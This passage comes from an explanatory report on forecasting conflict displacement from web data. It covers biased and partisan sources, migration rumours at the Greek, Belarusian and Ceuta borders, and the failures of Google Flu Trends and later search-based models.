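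Coverage also declines slowly during a long war, because journalists and readers lose interest unless something surprising happens. Baum and Zhukov call this coverage fatigue, and they chose Libya partly because the conflict was too short for it to affect the results much. In a war that lasts five years, the same shelling might produce ten articles in the first year and three in the fifth. Veldara's analysts would see insecurity buzz fall by 70 per cent, and their formula would cut the forecast by 45 per cent, because √0.3 is about 0.55. Comparing each week with a recent normal week would correct for some of this, but it would also hide a real, gradual change in the danger.

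### Official figures come from interested parties

Forecasters use official displacement counts to correct their models, but some come from governments that are fighting the war. IDMC's *Sustaining an essential dataset* (2025) states that governments provide about 18 per cent of its data on conflict displacement and 43 per cent of its data on disasters. IOM's tracking supplies about half of the conflict figures, but in many countries IOM collects them jointly with local authorities. IDMC checks the data itself and does not need anyone's approval to publish, but it asks partners in each country, including governments, to validate or endorse its estimates.

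A government may want a low displacement figure to show that it has the war under control, or a high one to attract aid. Return figures are especially open to manipulation, because returns suggest that a crisis is ending. In *Global Trends in Forced Migration*, a review for the International Association for the Study of Forced Migration, Canefe (2026) accuses states of manipulating data to report more returns. She puts returns worldwide at more than 6.9 million, including 1.9 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1.5 million in Syria and 1.2 million in Sudan. She argues that many of these people had little choice, because authorities had evicted them, withdrawn their aid or cancelled their legal status.

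Canefe writes as an advocate and does not show how any particular government altered a count. She is more convincing about what the figures mean, most clearly in the case of Afghanistan. She writes that Pakistan and Iran used crackdowns and expulsion orders to force about five million Afghans across the border in two years, but her list of returns gives only 874,900 for Afghanistan. The gap may come from different periods or different rules about who counts as a returning refugee. Either way, someone whom police put on a bus can be counted as a return, even though an aid agency at the border would see a new arrival who needs shelter.

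A falsely reported return reduces the flow that a model learns to predict. In the earlier example, the number of Veldara's displaced families rose from 1,400 to 1,900 in four weeks, or by 125 a week. If the governor strikes 300 families off the list as returned, when police have actually moved them to another district, the list shows 1,600 families, an increase of only 50 a week. Analysts who refit their model on this figure will conclude that violence drives out fewer people than it does, and their next forecasts will be too low even if every news report is accurate.

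Figures can also be wrong because nobody has checked them for a long time. In 2024, IDMC reviewed all its national totals of displaced people. It obtained updated data for Bangladesh and Guatemala, whose figures it hadn't been able to verify for more than twenty years, and dropped its totals for Nicaragua, Türkiye and Uganda because it couldn't confirm them. IDMC does not accuse any of these governments of manipulation. A program that treated the missing totals as zeros would wrongly record the end of three displacement crises in a single year. IDMC has also begun revising its older data to match its current methods, which should remove some of these false changes. Forecasters who saved an earlier copy need to replace it before fitting a model.

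An official figure may also be too low simply because the agency's remit is limited. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency covers only disasters that lead to a federal response. Using that agency's data alone, IDMC would have estimated 6.9 million disaster displacements in the United States in 2024. Its estimate rose to 11 million after it added smaller disasters from other sources, including local authorities and the media.

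### Why keep partisan and state sources?

The best reason to use a partisan source is that it may be the only one. Öberg explains that outlets closer to an event report smaller incidents and give more detail, because their audiences care about them. Those audiences are also more likely to have taken a side. An international agency may be less partisan about Veldara but never mention it, so using only detached sources would remove many of the reports of small attacks that a district forecast needs.

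The people who compile the main datasets use partisan sources because excluding them would leave gaps. UCDP draws on more than a thousand sources a year. Its most heavily used sources since 2018 include the Afghan defence ministry and the Chinese and Russian state news agencies, as well as independent newspapers and conflict-monitoring groups. IDMC fills similar gaps with data from groups that have an interest in the people they count. In Brazil, the Pastoral Land Commission, a church body, is the only organisation that monitors displacement caused by violence. In Bangladesh, Urdu-speaking Biharis collected data in 112 of their own displacement camps. Without these groups, there would be no data on either population.

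Slanted newspapers still report more on a war when the violence gets worse. In the Libya study, newspapers in non-democracies published 60 per cent more after days of above-average violence than after quieter days, and those in democracies published 75 per cent more. A statement that goes against an outlet's interests can be especially useful. If Veldara's state newspaper admits that the army has abandoned a village, analysts have more reason to believe it than if the rebels' channel makes the same claim.

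Two opposing partisan sources can also each report attacks that the other omits. Suppose that the army and the rebels each carry out ten attacks, and that each side's outlet reports 90 per cent of the enemy's attacks and 20 per cent of its own side's. Either outlet alone reports 11 of the 20. If they choose their stories independently, the chance that both omit an attack is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, so together they report about 18. An analyst who discarded the state newspaper would have only the 11 attacks reported by the rebels' channel, nine of which the army carried out.

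This works only if neither outlet invents attacks and the program can recognise the same attack in two accounts that blame different people. If it treats every report as a separate event, it will count 22 attacks. Both outlets also need people in the district. Once the army takes the whole district and closes the rebels' channel, only the state newspaper's record is left, and the share of army attacks that are reported falls from about nine in ten to two in ten.

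When the outlets miss the same events, analysts can ask people directly. For *What Online Surveys Can Tell Us About Violence, Unrest, and Human Rights*, Shaver, Loomis and Jobe ran anonymous online surveys in Bangladesh and Pakistan during political turmoil, and worked with local journalists to verify incidents that the major media would probably have missed. A similar survey in Veldara could reveal attacks that both outlets had ignored, if people there still had an internet connection and felt safe enough to answer.

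## What does misinformation do to the signal, and can it make people move?

Two opposing outlets can fill each other's gaps only if neither invents attacks, and people do invent things online. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Both can distort a warning in two ways. If a false story spreads that Veldara is emptying, posts about leaving multiply while everyone stays at home. A false story that the border will open at noon on Friday may cause real movement, because some families may believe it and leave.

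### False themes in Spanish-language tweets

In *Migration misinformation in Spanish-language Tweets during a pandemic*, published by IOM, Donato, Singh and colleagues (2021) searched about 745 million tweets from a random 10 per cent sample of Twitter between August 2020 and March 2021. The researchers, who belong to the Georgetown group that built the word lists for Iraq and Venezuela, first selected tweets that mentioned migrants, refugees or asylum seekers. They then went through frequent words and two-word phrases and chose by hand the ones that expressed common stereotypes, such as "steal my job" and "bring sickness". A program counted how many tweets contained a listed phrase each day.

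| Theme | Approximate number of tweets |
|---|---|
| Migrants as invaders or attackers | 220,000 |
| Migrants as terrorists or other criminals | 20,000 |
| Migrants as a drain on jobs and resources | 12,500 |
| Migrants as carriers of disease or "bioterrorists" | 5,000 |

The study's total is 273,526 tweets, slightly more than the sum of these rounded counts and about one in every 2,700 tweets searched. The sample contained around 1,110 of them on an average day and seldom fewer than 500, so the theme never went away, but news could sharply increase the number of tweets.

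Only a tenth of the tweets linked to an outside website. Of the links to the 100 most common sites, half went to national news outlets and 10 per cent (about 1,900) went to state-sponsored media, mostly to one Venezuelan site, mazo4f.com. The most popular site was OkDiario, a right-wing Spanish newspaper with poor ratings for accuracy, which received 16 per cent of all outside links. Blocking links to state media would therefore have removed very little of this text, although people can repeat a government's claim without linking to it.

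The program matched phrases and did not check claims, so the tweets it counted were not necessarily misinformation. Donato and colleagues state that they measured how much people talked about each theme, without separating those who supported it from those who rejected it. A tweet saying that migrants do *not* steal jobs could count as much as one saying that they do. The list also included "influx of migrants" and "migrant caravan", so it would have matched an accurate tweet about a real caravan, such as the one from Honduras that De Frutos García wrote about in *Misinformation and migration during the COVID-19 pandemic*. One of the twelve busiest days, 14 March 2021, coincided with genuine announcements by the US and Mexican governments about children travelling without their parents. The total therefore overstates the number of tweets making false claims with these phrases. It also leaves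 out false claims worded differently, because the team chose phrases for precision over coverage.

Many of these tweets also pose a problem for forecasters because they concern people who had already moved. On several of the busiest days, the most shared story was about migrants in Spain or Italy. Among the South American cities compared, Iquique in Chile appeared most often in the tweets about migrants, which surprised the researchers because most displaced Venezuelans live elsewhere. A program that detects talk of migration and assigns it to the place named would record a surge in Iquique and might predict that people there were about to leave.

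Some tweets even suggested movement in the wrong direction. Colombian officials estimated that more than 100,000 people left Colombia for Venezuela in the first months of the pandemic. President Maduro and the Venezuelan army denounced those who crossed by unofficial routes as bioterrorists, and the army promoted a hashtag urging people to report them. Tweets that repeated this message contained the words "Venezuela", "migrants" and "border", but they were about people going home. When Colombia's economy reopened later in 2020, the flow reversed, and the same words could then have referred to people leaving Venezuela.

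### When a speech moves the series

A companion study, *Misinformation About COVID-19 and Venezuelan Migration* (Donato, Singh and colleagues), looked at tweets about the virus, border closures and the reception of Venezuelans returning home. It found that several announcements by governments and political leaders were associated with structural shifts of different forms in the conversation, though this does not show that the announcements caused them. For a model fitted to earlier months, such a shift is a structural break. Some announcements, such as a border closure, can also change how many people move, so an analyst can't simply subtract their effect from the buzz.

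Not every announcement has an effect. In the IOM study, false themes did not increase in early November 2020, when Donald Trump was making false claims about migration in his re-election campaign, or just after Colombia offered temporary status to about a million Venezuelans in February 2021. Applying a fixed correction after every announcement would have been a mistake in both cases.

Suppose that in a quiet week a minister says Veldara's people are overrunning the capital. Twenty posts repeat the claim, 15 deny it, and one comes from a family who really are leaving. The program counts 36 posts about leaving. With no shelling and the usual insecurity buzz, the formula gives

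40 × √(36/1) = 240 families,

which is above the aid agency's alarm at 200. Without the 15 denials it would have given 183, so the people who corrected the minister set off the alarm.

Hoaxes about departures do the same thing more directly. Cazadores de Fake News' *How the 'Maduro Emptied His Prisons to Invade the U.S.' Rumor* traces a false story that Venezuela had released prisoners and sent them to the United States. A lawyer with more than 820,000 followers repeated it, and a later post with a video was reposted 5,000 times. A system that counted reposts would have added thousands of mentions of a departure that never happened.

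Real movements also attract false text, often when it is too late for a warning. At the end of July 2026, tens of thousands of people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a small Spanish territory on the North African coast. Most were back in Morocco by early August. El Salto's *De Toulouse a Ceuta* (2026) reports that people used the hashtag #invasiónCeuta more than 60,000 times from 30 July to 31 August, with misleading claims and calls to expel the migrants. A nowcast based on the hashtag would have shown a month-long crisis of arrivals.

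False text can also lower a signal that is measured as a share of the news, as in the yearly displacement forecasts. If 10 of 20 articles about a country are about violence, and 20 more then repeat a false story about its currency, the share about violence falls from a half to a quarter even though the violence has not changed.

### Northern Greece, April 2019

Evidence for the second effect, in which people act on a false claim, comes mostly from journalists. One of the clearest cases began in February 2019, when, according to IranWire, Iraqi and Syrian refugees in Turkey announced a campaign called the Caravan of Hope. They planned to gather in Edirne, near the Greek border, and travel to Greece by land. Balkan countries had closed their borders in 2016, leaving tens of thousands of refugees and migrants stuck in Greece.

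The false claims came afterwards. One Arabic message said Greece would open its border with North Macedonia at midday on 5 April, and other reports said charities had chartered buses on the other side, according to RFE/RL's *Greek Police Clash With Refugees At North Macedonia Border After False Reports*. UNHCR's office in Greece warned people beforehand not to go. On 4 April, several hundred people in Athens tried to board trains north. About 600 gathered near the Diavata camp, outside Thessaloniki, from 5 April, according to Get the Trolls Out's *How the Hungarian media turned a story into a scary caravan*. DW's *What refugees face on Europe's new Balkan route* (2019) reports that around 2,000 people believed the rumour and set out. The border stayed shut, police used tear gas, and the last of the people gave up after three days. Turkish media also reported that authorities in Turkey had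 detained some 1,200 people heading for the Greek border after a similar rumour.

People had wanted to leave Greece for three years, so that wish can't explain why they moved when they did. Some had planned to travel before the rumour spread, so it can't explain everything. But the false claim seems to have influenced at least one refugee, who told IranWire that he had walked towards the police line with his wife and three-year-old child because he had heard that the border was open. The 2,000 people who went were about 3 per cent of the roughly 70,000 refugees then in Greece and the Western Balkans. A model that treated talk of an open border as a sign that everyone was about to go would have overestimated the number who went by a factor of 35.

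### The Belarus border, November 2021

In Belarus, people were moving in large numbers well before the best-known call to gather. The government had made visas easier for Iraqis to get, and by October border guards and the security service, the KGB, were driving people from Minsk to the Polish border, according to OSW's *Belarus* (2021). The Polish government's *Political crisis initiated by the regime of Alexander Lukashenka* (2021) reports over 3,500 attempts to cross illegally in August, nearly 7,700 in September and over 17,400 in October. There had been 120 in all of 2020.

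*Then I understood what they want*, an investigation by Lithuania's public broadcaster LRT, reconstructs what happened next. On 5 November, a young man posted a video urging Kurds and Arabs to assemble on the 7th and go in one big group so they wouldn't have to pay smugglers. Around a hundred people turned up in central Minsk the next day, and he complained that thousands should have come. The location of a petrol station near the border then spread on Kurdish social media. On 8 November a crowd marched from there to the fence. DW's *Poland says Belarus 'fully' controls migrant convoy* (2021) cites an estimate of at least 3,000 people.

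Much of this text was accurate. A convoy did leave from the petrol station, but the claim that Poland would let people in was false. Mohammad Faraj, an Iraqi Kurd, had given up on crossing and gone to a hotel in Minsk when he saw a Facebook video saying that Poland was about to open the border. According to Deccan Herald's *How Facebook's fake news helped fuel Europe's border crisis*, he travelled 190 miles back and spent ten days in the camp. BBC's *Poland-Belarus* cites migrants and relatives who said that many others in the crowd had already been trapped in the forest for days. The messages changed when and where these people tried to cross, but they would probably have tried anyway.

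The monthly figures also suggest that the calls affected timing more than numbers. October's attempts averaged about 560 a day, so a crowd of 3,000 equalled less than six days of attempts at that rate. In November, the month of the convoy, attempts fell to nearly 8,900. That fall doesn't prove the calls brought in nobody new, because that month the United Arab Emirates also stopped Iraqis and Syrians from boarding flights to Minsk, and Iraq prepared to fly its citizens home.

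Data from Frontex, the EU border agency, put the peak even earlier. Its *Migratory situation in October* (2021) reports that arrivals on the EU's eastern land route reached a high of over 3,200 in July and then decreased. The Frontex and Polish series both peak before November, although Frontex reports detected crossings and Poland reported attempts, and one person can make several attempts.

A second rumour the following week, which promised a safe corridor or buses to Germany on Monday 15 November, is even harder to assess. According to Coakley's *Poland tells desperate migrants not to believe rumours promising safe route*, the Polish government texted every foreign phone in the border area that it would let nobody through. Thousands of people moved from the camp to the official crossing, but DW's *Poland says Belarus is escorting migrants to border* (2021) reports that the Polish authorities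 accused Belarusian forces of taking them there. If they did, the crowd's arrival doesn't show whether the rumour or the soldiers moved it.

### Three calls to cross into Ceuta

Ceuta allows a better comparison, because similar calls circulated there three times and met different levels of policing.

| When | Policing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The heaviest deployment that Fnideq, the town opposite Ceuta, had seen | About 3,000 to 4,500 attempts, all of which failed according to the Moroccan government |
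| Late July 2026 | The authorities reacted late | About 72,000 people reached Ceuta, and at least 96 died |
| Mid-August 2026 | Tight on both sides | Some 300 arrests of migrants on the way |

The range for 2024 comes from two official counts. A government spokesman gave a figure of about 3,000 attempts, according to Reuters' *Morocco arrests 152 people for allegedly inciting illegal migration to Ceuta* (2024). *Moroccan Forces Intercept 4,455 Migrants, Including 519 Foreigners, Attempting to Enter Ceuta* (Faouzi, 2024) gives 4,455 for 11 to 16 September. Morocco had stopped just over 11,000 attempts around Ceuta between January and early September, according to ABC News' *Moroccan authorities stop migration attempt into Spanish enclave of Ceuta*. The daily rate implied by the higher count is more than 15 times the usual rate. Some of that increase may come from extra police catching people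 they would otherwise have missed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Runaway online rumors sparked frantic rush by migrants to the Spanish territory* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the July crossing began. An Instagram account claimed that the border would be open. TikTok videos showed where to swim, and Facebook users shared screenshots from ship-tracking sites to show when fewer coastguard patrols were out. Within hours, young people were filling buses and trains to Fnideq. A 17-year-old said he decided to go after seeing online that the border was open.

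There were other causes too. In Morocco, 37 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 were out of work. Some migrants had misread a Spanish plan to legalise people already living in Spain as an offer to newcomers, and a Spanish court had limited the authorities' power to send swimmers straight back. None of this changed much in the last week of July, so it better explains why so many people were willing to go than why they went at the same time. Migration activists said that attempts on Ceuta are common, but that this time the rumours led thousands of people to go at once instead of in small groups.

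The rumour also became partly true. Once guards had failed to stop the first crowds, posts saying that thousands were getting across were correct, and a 16-year-old joined the rush after seeing one. From then on, posts were a result of the movement as well as a cause of it. A lead-lag analysis with daily data could easily miss this, because it all happened within a few days.

In mid-August people posted calls for another mass crossing. The Irish Times' *Morocco arrests more than 100 people attempting to enter Ceuta* (2026) reported at least 111 arrests, and PBS's *Moroccan security forces arrest nearly 300 migrants trying to reach Spain's Ceuta* later reported 294 migrants arrested, plus 61 Moroccans accused of helping them. Policing probably accounts for much of the difference from July, but by then people had also seen the deaths and the mass returns, so fewer may have believed the calls.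 The three episodes support the conclusion that a rumour can set the date for people who already want to go, and that the number who get through depends heavily on the guards. This is more limited than the claim in CNA's *How online disinformation fuelled Ceuta migrant surge* (2026) that false claims drove tens of thousands of people to cross.

### What a forecaster can take from these cases

All these cases became news because people gathered. Journalists rarely report rumours that nobody acted on, so we can't tell from these cases how often a rumour of an open border leads to movement. They also mostly interviewed people who had made the journey, not those who read the same post and stayed at home. The first call in Minsk, which drew a hundred people instead of thousands, is a rare record of a near-failure.

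The cases also differ from the displacement most warning systems try to predict. The refugees in Greece had fled their homes long before, and many of the young Moroccans were looking for work. None of the cases shows a false report driving people out of a town in a war. A false report of approaching soldiers would plausibly empty a village faster than a promise of open borders would, since staying could be fatal, but these cases are not evidence for that.

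Such rumours are of limited practical use because they spread so soon before people move. The video call in Belarus came three days before the march, and the Moroccans set off within hours. An agency that needs six weeks to order supplies could do little in that time, though it could send medical staff or water. The posts did give a meeting point and often a time, which few other sources offer, and a filter that deleted every false claim would have deleted some of those notices. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Officials in Ceuta said they had warned the Spanish government of a surge in arrivals before the deadly crush, but the interior ministry said it had received no warning of a mass arrival.

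A program would also have trouble with the geography. The messages in Belarus named a petrol station at the border, while the people who read them were in Minsk or the forest. Assigning each post to the place it names correctly identifies where people will arrive, but not where they will leave from.

### Coordinated accounts

It is often unclear whether anyone organised a rumour. After the July crossing, Morocco's interior ministry blamed misinformation and said the wave was not spontaneous, but at first offered no evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Morocco links social media campaign to mass Ceuta border rush* reports on an investigation that traced a weeks-long campaign across TikTok, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. According to *Ceuta* (Nicolaus, 2026), the German newsroom CORRECTIV looked for a centrally directed campaign and had found no concrete evidence of one by 21 August. Both findings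 could be right, because many people can promote the same crossing for weeks without anyone directing them.

The evidence from Belarus is similarly mixed. *Belarusian KGB set up fake social media accounts to inflame migrant crisis* (Williams, 2021) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, linked 41 fake accounts to the Belarusian KGB. The accounts posed as journalists and activists and criticised Polish border guards, which is different from promising open borders. The article in Deccan Herald, published before Meta's findings, says there was no evidence that Lukashenko had run a coordinated campaign to feed migrants false information. The organiser of the convoy told LRT that the idea was his own, although Belarusian officers supplied the migrants with wire-cutters and axes.

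State media did spread encouraging falsehoods. According to PISM, a Polish research institute, Belarusian outlets used two phone calls between Lukashenko and Angela Merkel to suggest that Germany had agreed to a humanitarian corridor. *Lukashenko uses Kremlin's playbook to spread disinformation about the surge of migrants* (2021) reports that fact-checkers at DebunkEU.org reviewed 2,797 items from October 2021 and judged 872 of them (31 per cent) false or misleading. Of these, 714 came from sources linked to the Kremlin. The fact-checkers had deliberately included hostile media, so the 31 per cent is not the share of false items a migrant would have seen on Facebook.

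The first effect, distorting a count, doesn't require the accounts to persuade anyone. Atlantic Council's *#AlertaVenezuela* (2020) describes a network that attached hashtags attacking the opposition leader Juan Guaidó to random, unrelated text. The posts increased the number of mentions, and the hashtags reached Twitter's list of trending topics. Twitter detects trends automatically, based partly on volume, so the case suggests that meaningless posts can help mislead an automatic detector. A displacement model that counts mentions has the same weakness, though few people have had a reason to exploit it so far.

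### Generated text and images

Random text is easy for a person to recognise as fake. A language model can instead write ten believable posts, each in different words and local slang, at almost no cost. Different wording is then no longer a sign of independent witnesses. Suppose that in a quiet week somebody publishes ten posts about Veldara, each saying that rockets are falling and the writer's family is leaving. If the ten are identical, a filter for copies keeps one, and the formula gives

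40 × √(3/2) × √(2/1) = 69 families.

If a language model has reworded them, the filter keeps all ten and the result is

40 × √(12/2) × √(11/1) = 325 families.

Generated news sites could do similar damage to the event series. Three invented articles about one invented shelling might give different streets and death tolls, so a program could record three events. A generated photograph of smoke over the market could then mislead the analyst who checks the program's work. The analyst would see posts, articles and a picture that agree, although the errors all came from one person.

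It is uncertain how much this already affects displacement forecasts, and it will be hard to establish afterwards. The Associated Press could not find out who ran many of the accounts behind the Ceuta rumours, and several of the accounts disappeared soon after the crossings. A team that collected the posts a month later would miss some of those published before the movement. It could not check whether a person or a program had written the missing posts, and it would underestimate how much warning the text had given. Analysts therefore need saved copies of both posts and event data.

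People can also act on the warnings themselves. *Using Social Media to Monitor Conflict-Related Migration* (2022), a review of the field, notes that residents can read published forecasts on their phones and may flee earlier and in greater numbers as a result. The review raises this as a risk but does not measure it. In Veldara, ten generated posts could trigger a public warning, which could frighten 200 families into leaving. The next official count would then show a large movement in the week the model had predicted one, and refitting the model would give such posts more weight.

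## Why did earlier attempts to nowcast from web data fail?

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented web nowcast to fail, and it failed without anyone planting false text. From 2008 to 2015, Google used searches to estimate the level of flu in the United States before official figures came out. Flu is easier to nowcast than displacement because official figures arrive every week, only one to two weeks late. Even so, the service missed the start of a pandemic and later reported more than twice the official level of illness.

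### How Google chose its search terms

Google was trying to estimate the share of visits to doctors that concern flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects this figure from clinics. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe a method that assumed nothing about what sick people search for. They took 50 million common queries and tested each one separately against 128 weeks of CDC data in nine regions. They then ranked the queries by fit and added up the best ones, stopping at 45 because that number gave the best results. The final model was

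logit(P) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × logit(Q)

where P is the share of doctor visits, Q is the 45 queries' combined share of all searches, and logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Because the model adds the queries together, a surge in any one of them raises the whole estimate.

On 42 later weeks that the team had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But the test covered another ordinary flu season, so it could not show whether the searches followed flu or just winter. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball. With 50 million candidates and only four winters, some queries will match by chance or because they are seasonal. Choosing them is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in past data that will not hold later. The cut-off at 45 excluded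 the basketball queries, but searches about bronchitis may also follow winter more closely than they follow flu.

A model's estimates can also correlate strongly with the true figures while being far too high or too low. If the estimates were exactly double the true figure every week, the correlation would be a perfect 1.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

The H1N1 pandemic reached the United States in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the model's correlation with the official series fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave, even with two weeks of intense media attention left out. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how much flu-like illness exceeded its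 normal level for the time of year. In spring 2009, Google's estimate of the national excess was about 3 per cent of the official one.

People's searches changed during the 2009 flu pandemic. They searched for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia less than the level of illness would have predicted. These queries, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48 per cent of the search volume in Google's original model. Google released a new model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, and those about symptoms made up most of the search volume. The new model's correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but Google had used that wave to build it.

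The new model then overestimated flu-like illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). In the first week of 2012, its estimate was about 65 per cent above the CDC's figure. The largest error came in the week beginning 13 January 2013, when Google estimated that 10.56 per cent of doctor visits were for flu-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52 per cent.

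Olson and colleagues calculated that Google Flu Trends' estimate of excess flu-like illness for the 2012–13 season was 2.7 times the official one. Yet its weekly estimates still had an R-squared of 0.90 with the official series, so an analyst who checked only whether the two rose and fell together would have thought the model was working well.

### News, new search features and a neglected baseline

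In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues argue that Google Flu Trends erred because heavy news coverage led worried people to search for flu. Ginsberg's team had warned of this in 2009. The service had a filter for sudden spikes, because news-driven searches usually subsided within three to seven days, but the filter missed a surge that lasted all season. Google had also stopped its yearly refitting of the model because the 2009 version seemed to work well.

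The engineers tried other models on the same weeks. These are their estimates for the worst one, when the official figure was 4.52 per cent:

| Model | Estimate | Excess over official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use, built in 2009 | 10.56% | 6.04 points |
| Same model, refitted on data to 2012 | 8.21% | 3.69 points |
| Elastic net, with a separate weight for each query | 5.82% | 1.30 points |

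Refitting alone would have removed about 39 per cent of the error, and the elastic net 78 per cent. The second figure may be too high, because the engineers chose the elastic net after they knew how the season had gone.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause. Earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu had not produced overestimates like these, and the errors were already large in 2011–12, before the burst of coverage. They attribute the errors at least partly to changes in Google's search engine. In 2011 Google announced that it would suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it would show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone who searched for "flu" might then click on a suggested search for flu remedies and so add to the count without anyone else falling ill. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not test it properly because Google kept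 the list of queries secret. Google had a reason for the secrecy, since searches for one of the queries increased immediately after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

The other criticism, which is easier to test, is that Google's model did not use recent official figures, although last week's flu level is a good guide to this week's. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating the most recent figure was more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

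In late 2013 Google added an elastic net and a correction for news coverage to its model. The estimates fell, but the estimated peak that winter was still about 30 per cent too high. Over 30 weeks the average error was 0.21 percentage points, against 0.23 for a model that used only old CDC figures and the time of year. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with the old CDC figures and corrected for Google's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.09. The national series was too short to rule out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions. The searches contained useful information that Google's model had used poorly.

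### ARGO and other models that kept refitting

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model along these lines. In simplified form it is

y<sub>t</sub> = μ + Σ α<sub>j</sub> y<sub>t−j</sub> + Σ β<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i,t</sub>

where y<sub>t</sub> is this week's flu level, y<sub>t−j</sub> is the official level j weeks ago, and x<sub>i,t</sub> is the volume of searches for term i this week. Every week the program re-estimates all the coefficients on the previous two years of data. A penalty on large coefficients sets the weak ones to zero, so that on average only 14 of the 100 search terms remain. If people stop searching for "pnumonia" when they have flu, the term loses its weight as new official figures come in.

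The table shows the model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate than repeating that figure.

| Model | 2009–2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Last three official figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
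| Last three official figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Google's own result for 2009 is probably too favourable, because its revised model was fitted to data that included part of that period. Adding Google's estimate to official figures improved the results in the pandemic but made them slightly worse in 2012–13 (third row). ARGO did well in both periods, but comparing it with the second row does not show how much the search data helped, because ARGO also used official figures from up to a year earlier and so could capture seasonal patterns.

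Other teams got similar results. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, reduced the average error by 16 to 53 per cent by adding Google's estimates to past flu levels, depending on how much past data they used for fitting. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that the CDC's first figures are incomplete and change for weeks, so earlier critics had compared Google with numbers nobody had at the time. They corrected Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data from both sources. This reduced the squared error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first release, which came out later.

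These repairs all depend on prompt official counts. ARGO underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic but corrected itself the following week because it had a new CDC figure. In Veldara, where the last count is four months old, the same program would keep using the wrong coefficients for at least that long. Refitting it every week would not help without a new count.

### Searches for Greece

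Migration researchers hoped that search data would track border crossings as they had seemed to track flu. In a preliminary conference paper, *Can Google Trends Forecast Forced Migration Flows?*, Connor (2017) studied Syrians and Iraqis who travelled through Turkey to Greece in 2015 and 2016. Search data often don't show who is searching, but less than 1 per cent of Turkey's other residents spoke Arabic, so he could treat Arabic searches there as mostly coming from Syrians and Iraqis.

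Throughout 2015, searches for "Greece" in Arabic rose and fell with arrivals on the Greek coast two months later. The relationship weakened in February and March 2016 and was poor from April. In March, the EU and Turkey had agreed that Greece could send new arrivals back. Connor suggests that searches can predict movement only while people are free to move, though he notes that many of those with the money and contacts to travel may already have left. Either way, people who wanted to go did not necessarily go. If soldiers closed the road south from Veldara, families might keep searching for it, and a model fitted while the road was open would forecast departures that could not happen.

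The two-month lead is also doubtful. Connor tested lags of zero to three months and chose the one with the highest correlation, although all four correlations were fairly high. He regards "Greece" as a practical search by people about to travel, and notes that in the week before the deal took effect, such searches peaked in the middle of the night, when boats usually left. If he is right, the searches should come hours or days before an arrival, and a two-month lead needs another explanation. The data cover only 24 months and one large rise and fall, so many lags would fit, as with the Ukrainian border crossings. Connor also found that Arabic-language searches for "German" in Germany tracked asylum applications in the same month, but the equivalent searches in Sweden and the Netherlands showed no correlation or returned no data.

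In *Searching for a Better Life*, Böhme, Gröger and Stöhr (2019) used online searches in many countries of origin to predict migration between pairs of countries, and found that the searches outperformed every established predictor. The advantage was greatest for changes over time within the same pair. These are harder to predict than differences between pairs, because distance, language and existing migrant communities explain much of why one route is busier than another but barely change from year to year. Survey data also suggested that the searches partly reflected real intentions to move. But the study covers international migration in general, and someone planning to take a job abroad has more time to search than a family under shelling.

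André Gröger also worked on the monthly forecasts of refugee flows to the EU, in which search data did well on months the model had not seen. Those results are better evidence that search data can help forecast forced migration, at least on long journeys.

Şanlitürk and Billari (2025), in *Search for a new home*, compared searches for the names of Turkish provinces with the number of Syrians registered in each from 2016 to 2019, and found a positive relationship. Most of this period came after Connor's correlation had broken down, but the two results are compatible because they measure different things. Şanlitürk and Billari studied where Syrians lived inside Turkey, while Connor studied how many reached Greece, which is what the deal with the EU mainly obstructed.

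### The same search, a different number

Google Trends also gives different numbers for the same search on different days. Connor found that weekly values rarely shifted by more than 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale. A 10-point shift is minor at a peak, but it is half the value when the index is at 20. Yang and colleagues downloaded the same terms on 25 days in April 2015 and ran ARGO on each version. ARGO's results varied about a third as much as those of an earlier search-based model, and it remained the most accurate on average.

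Analysts can reduce this error by averaging several downloads, but averaging does not help where there are too few searches. Kandula and Shaman note that a related Google service reports a search term as zero when its volume falls below a threshold, and Google Flu Trends tended to make larger errors in states with small populations. A district the size of Veldara might show zeros for months, then jump above zero when a few more people search.

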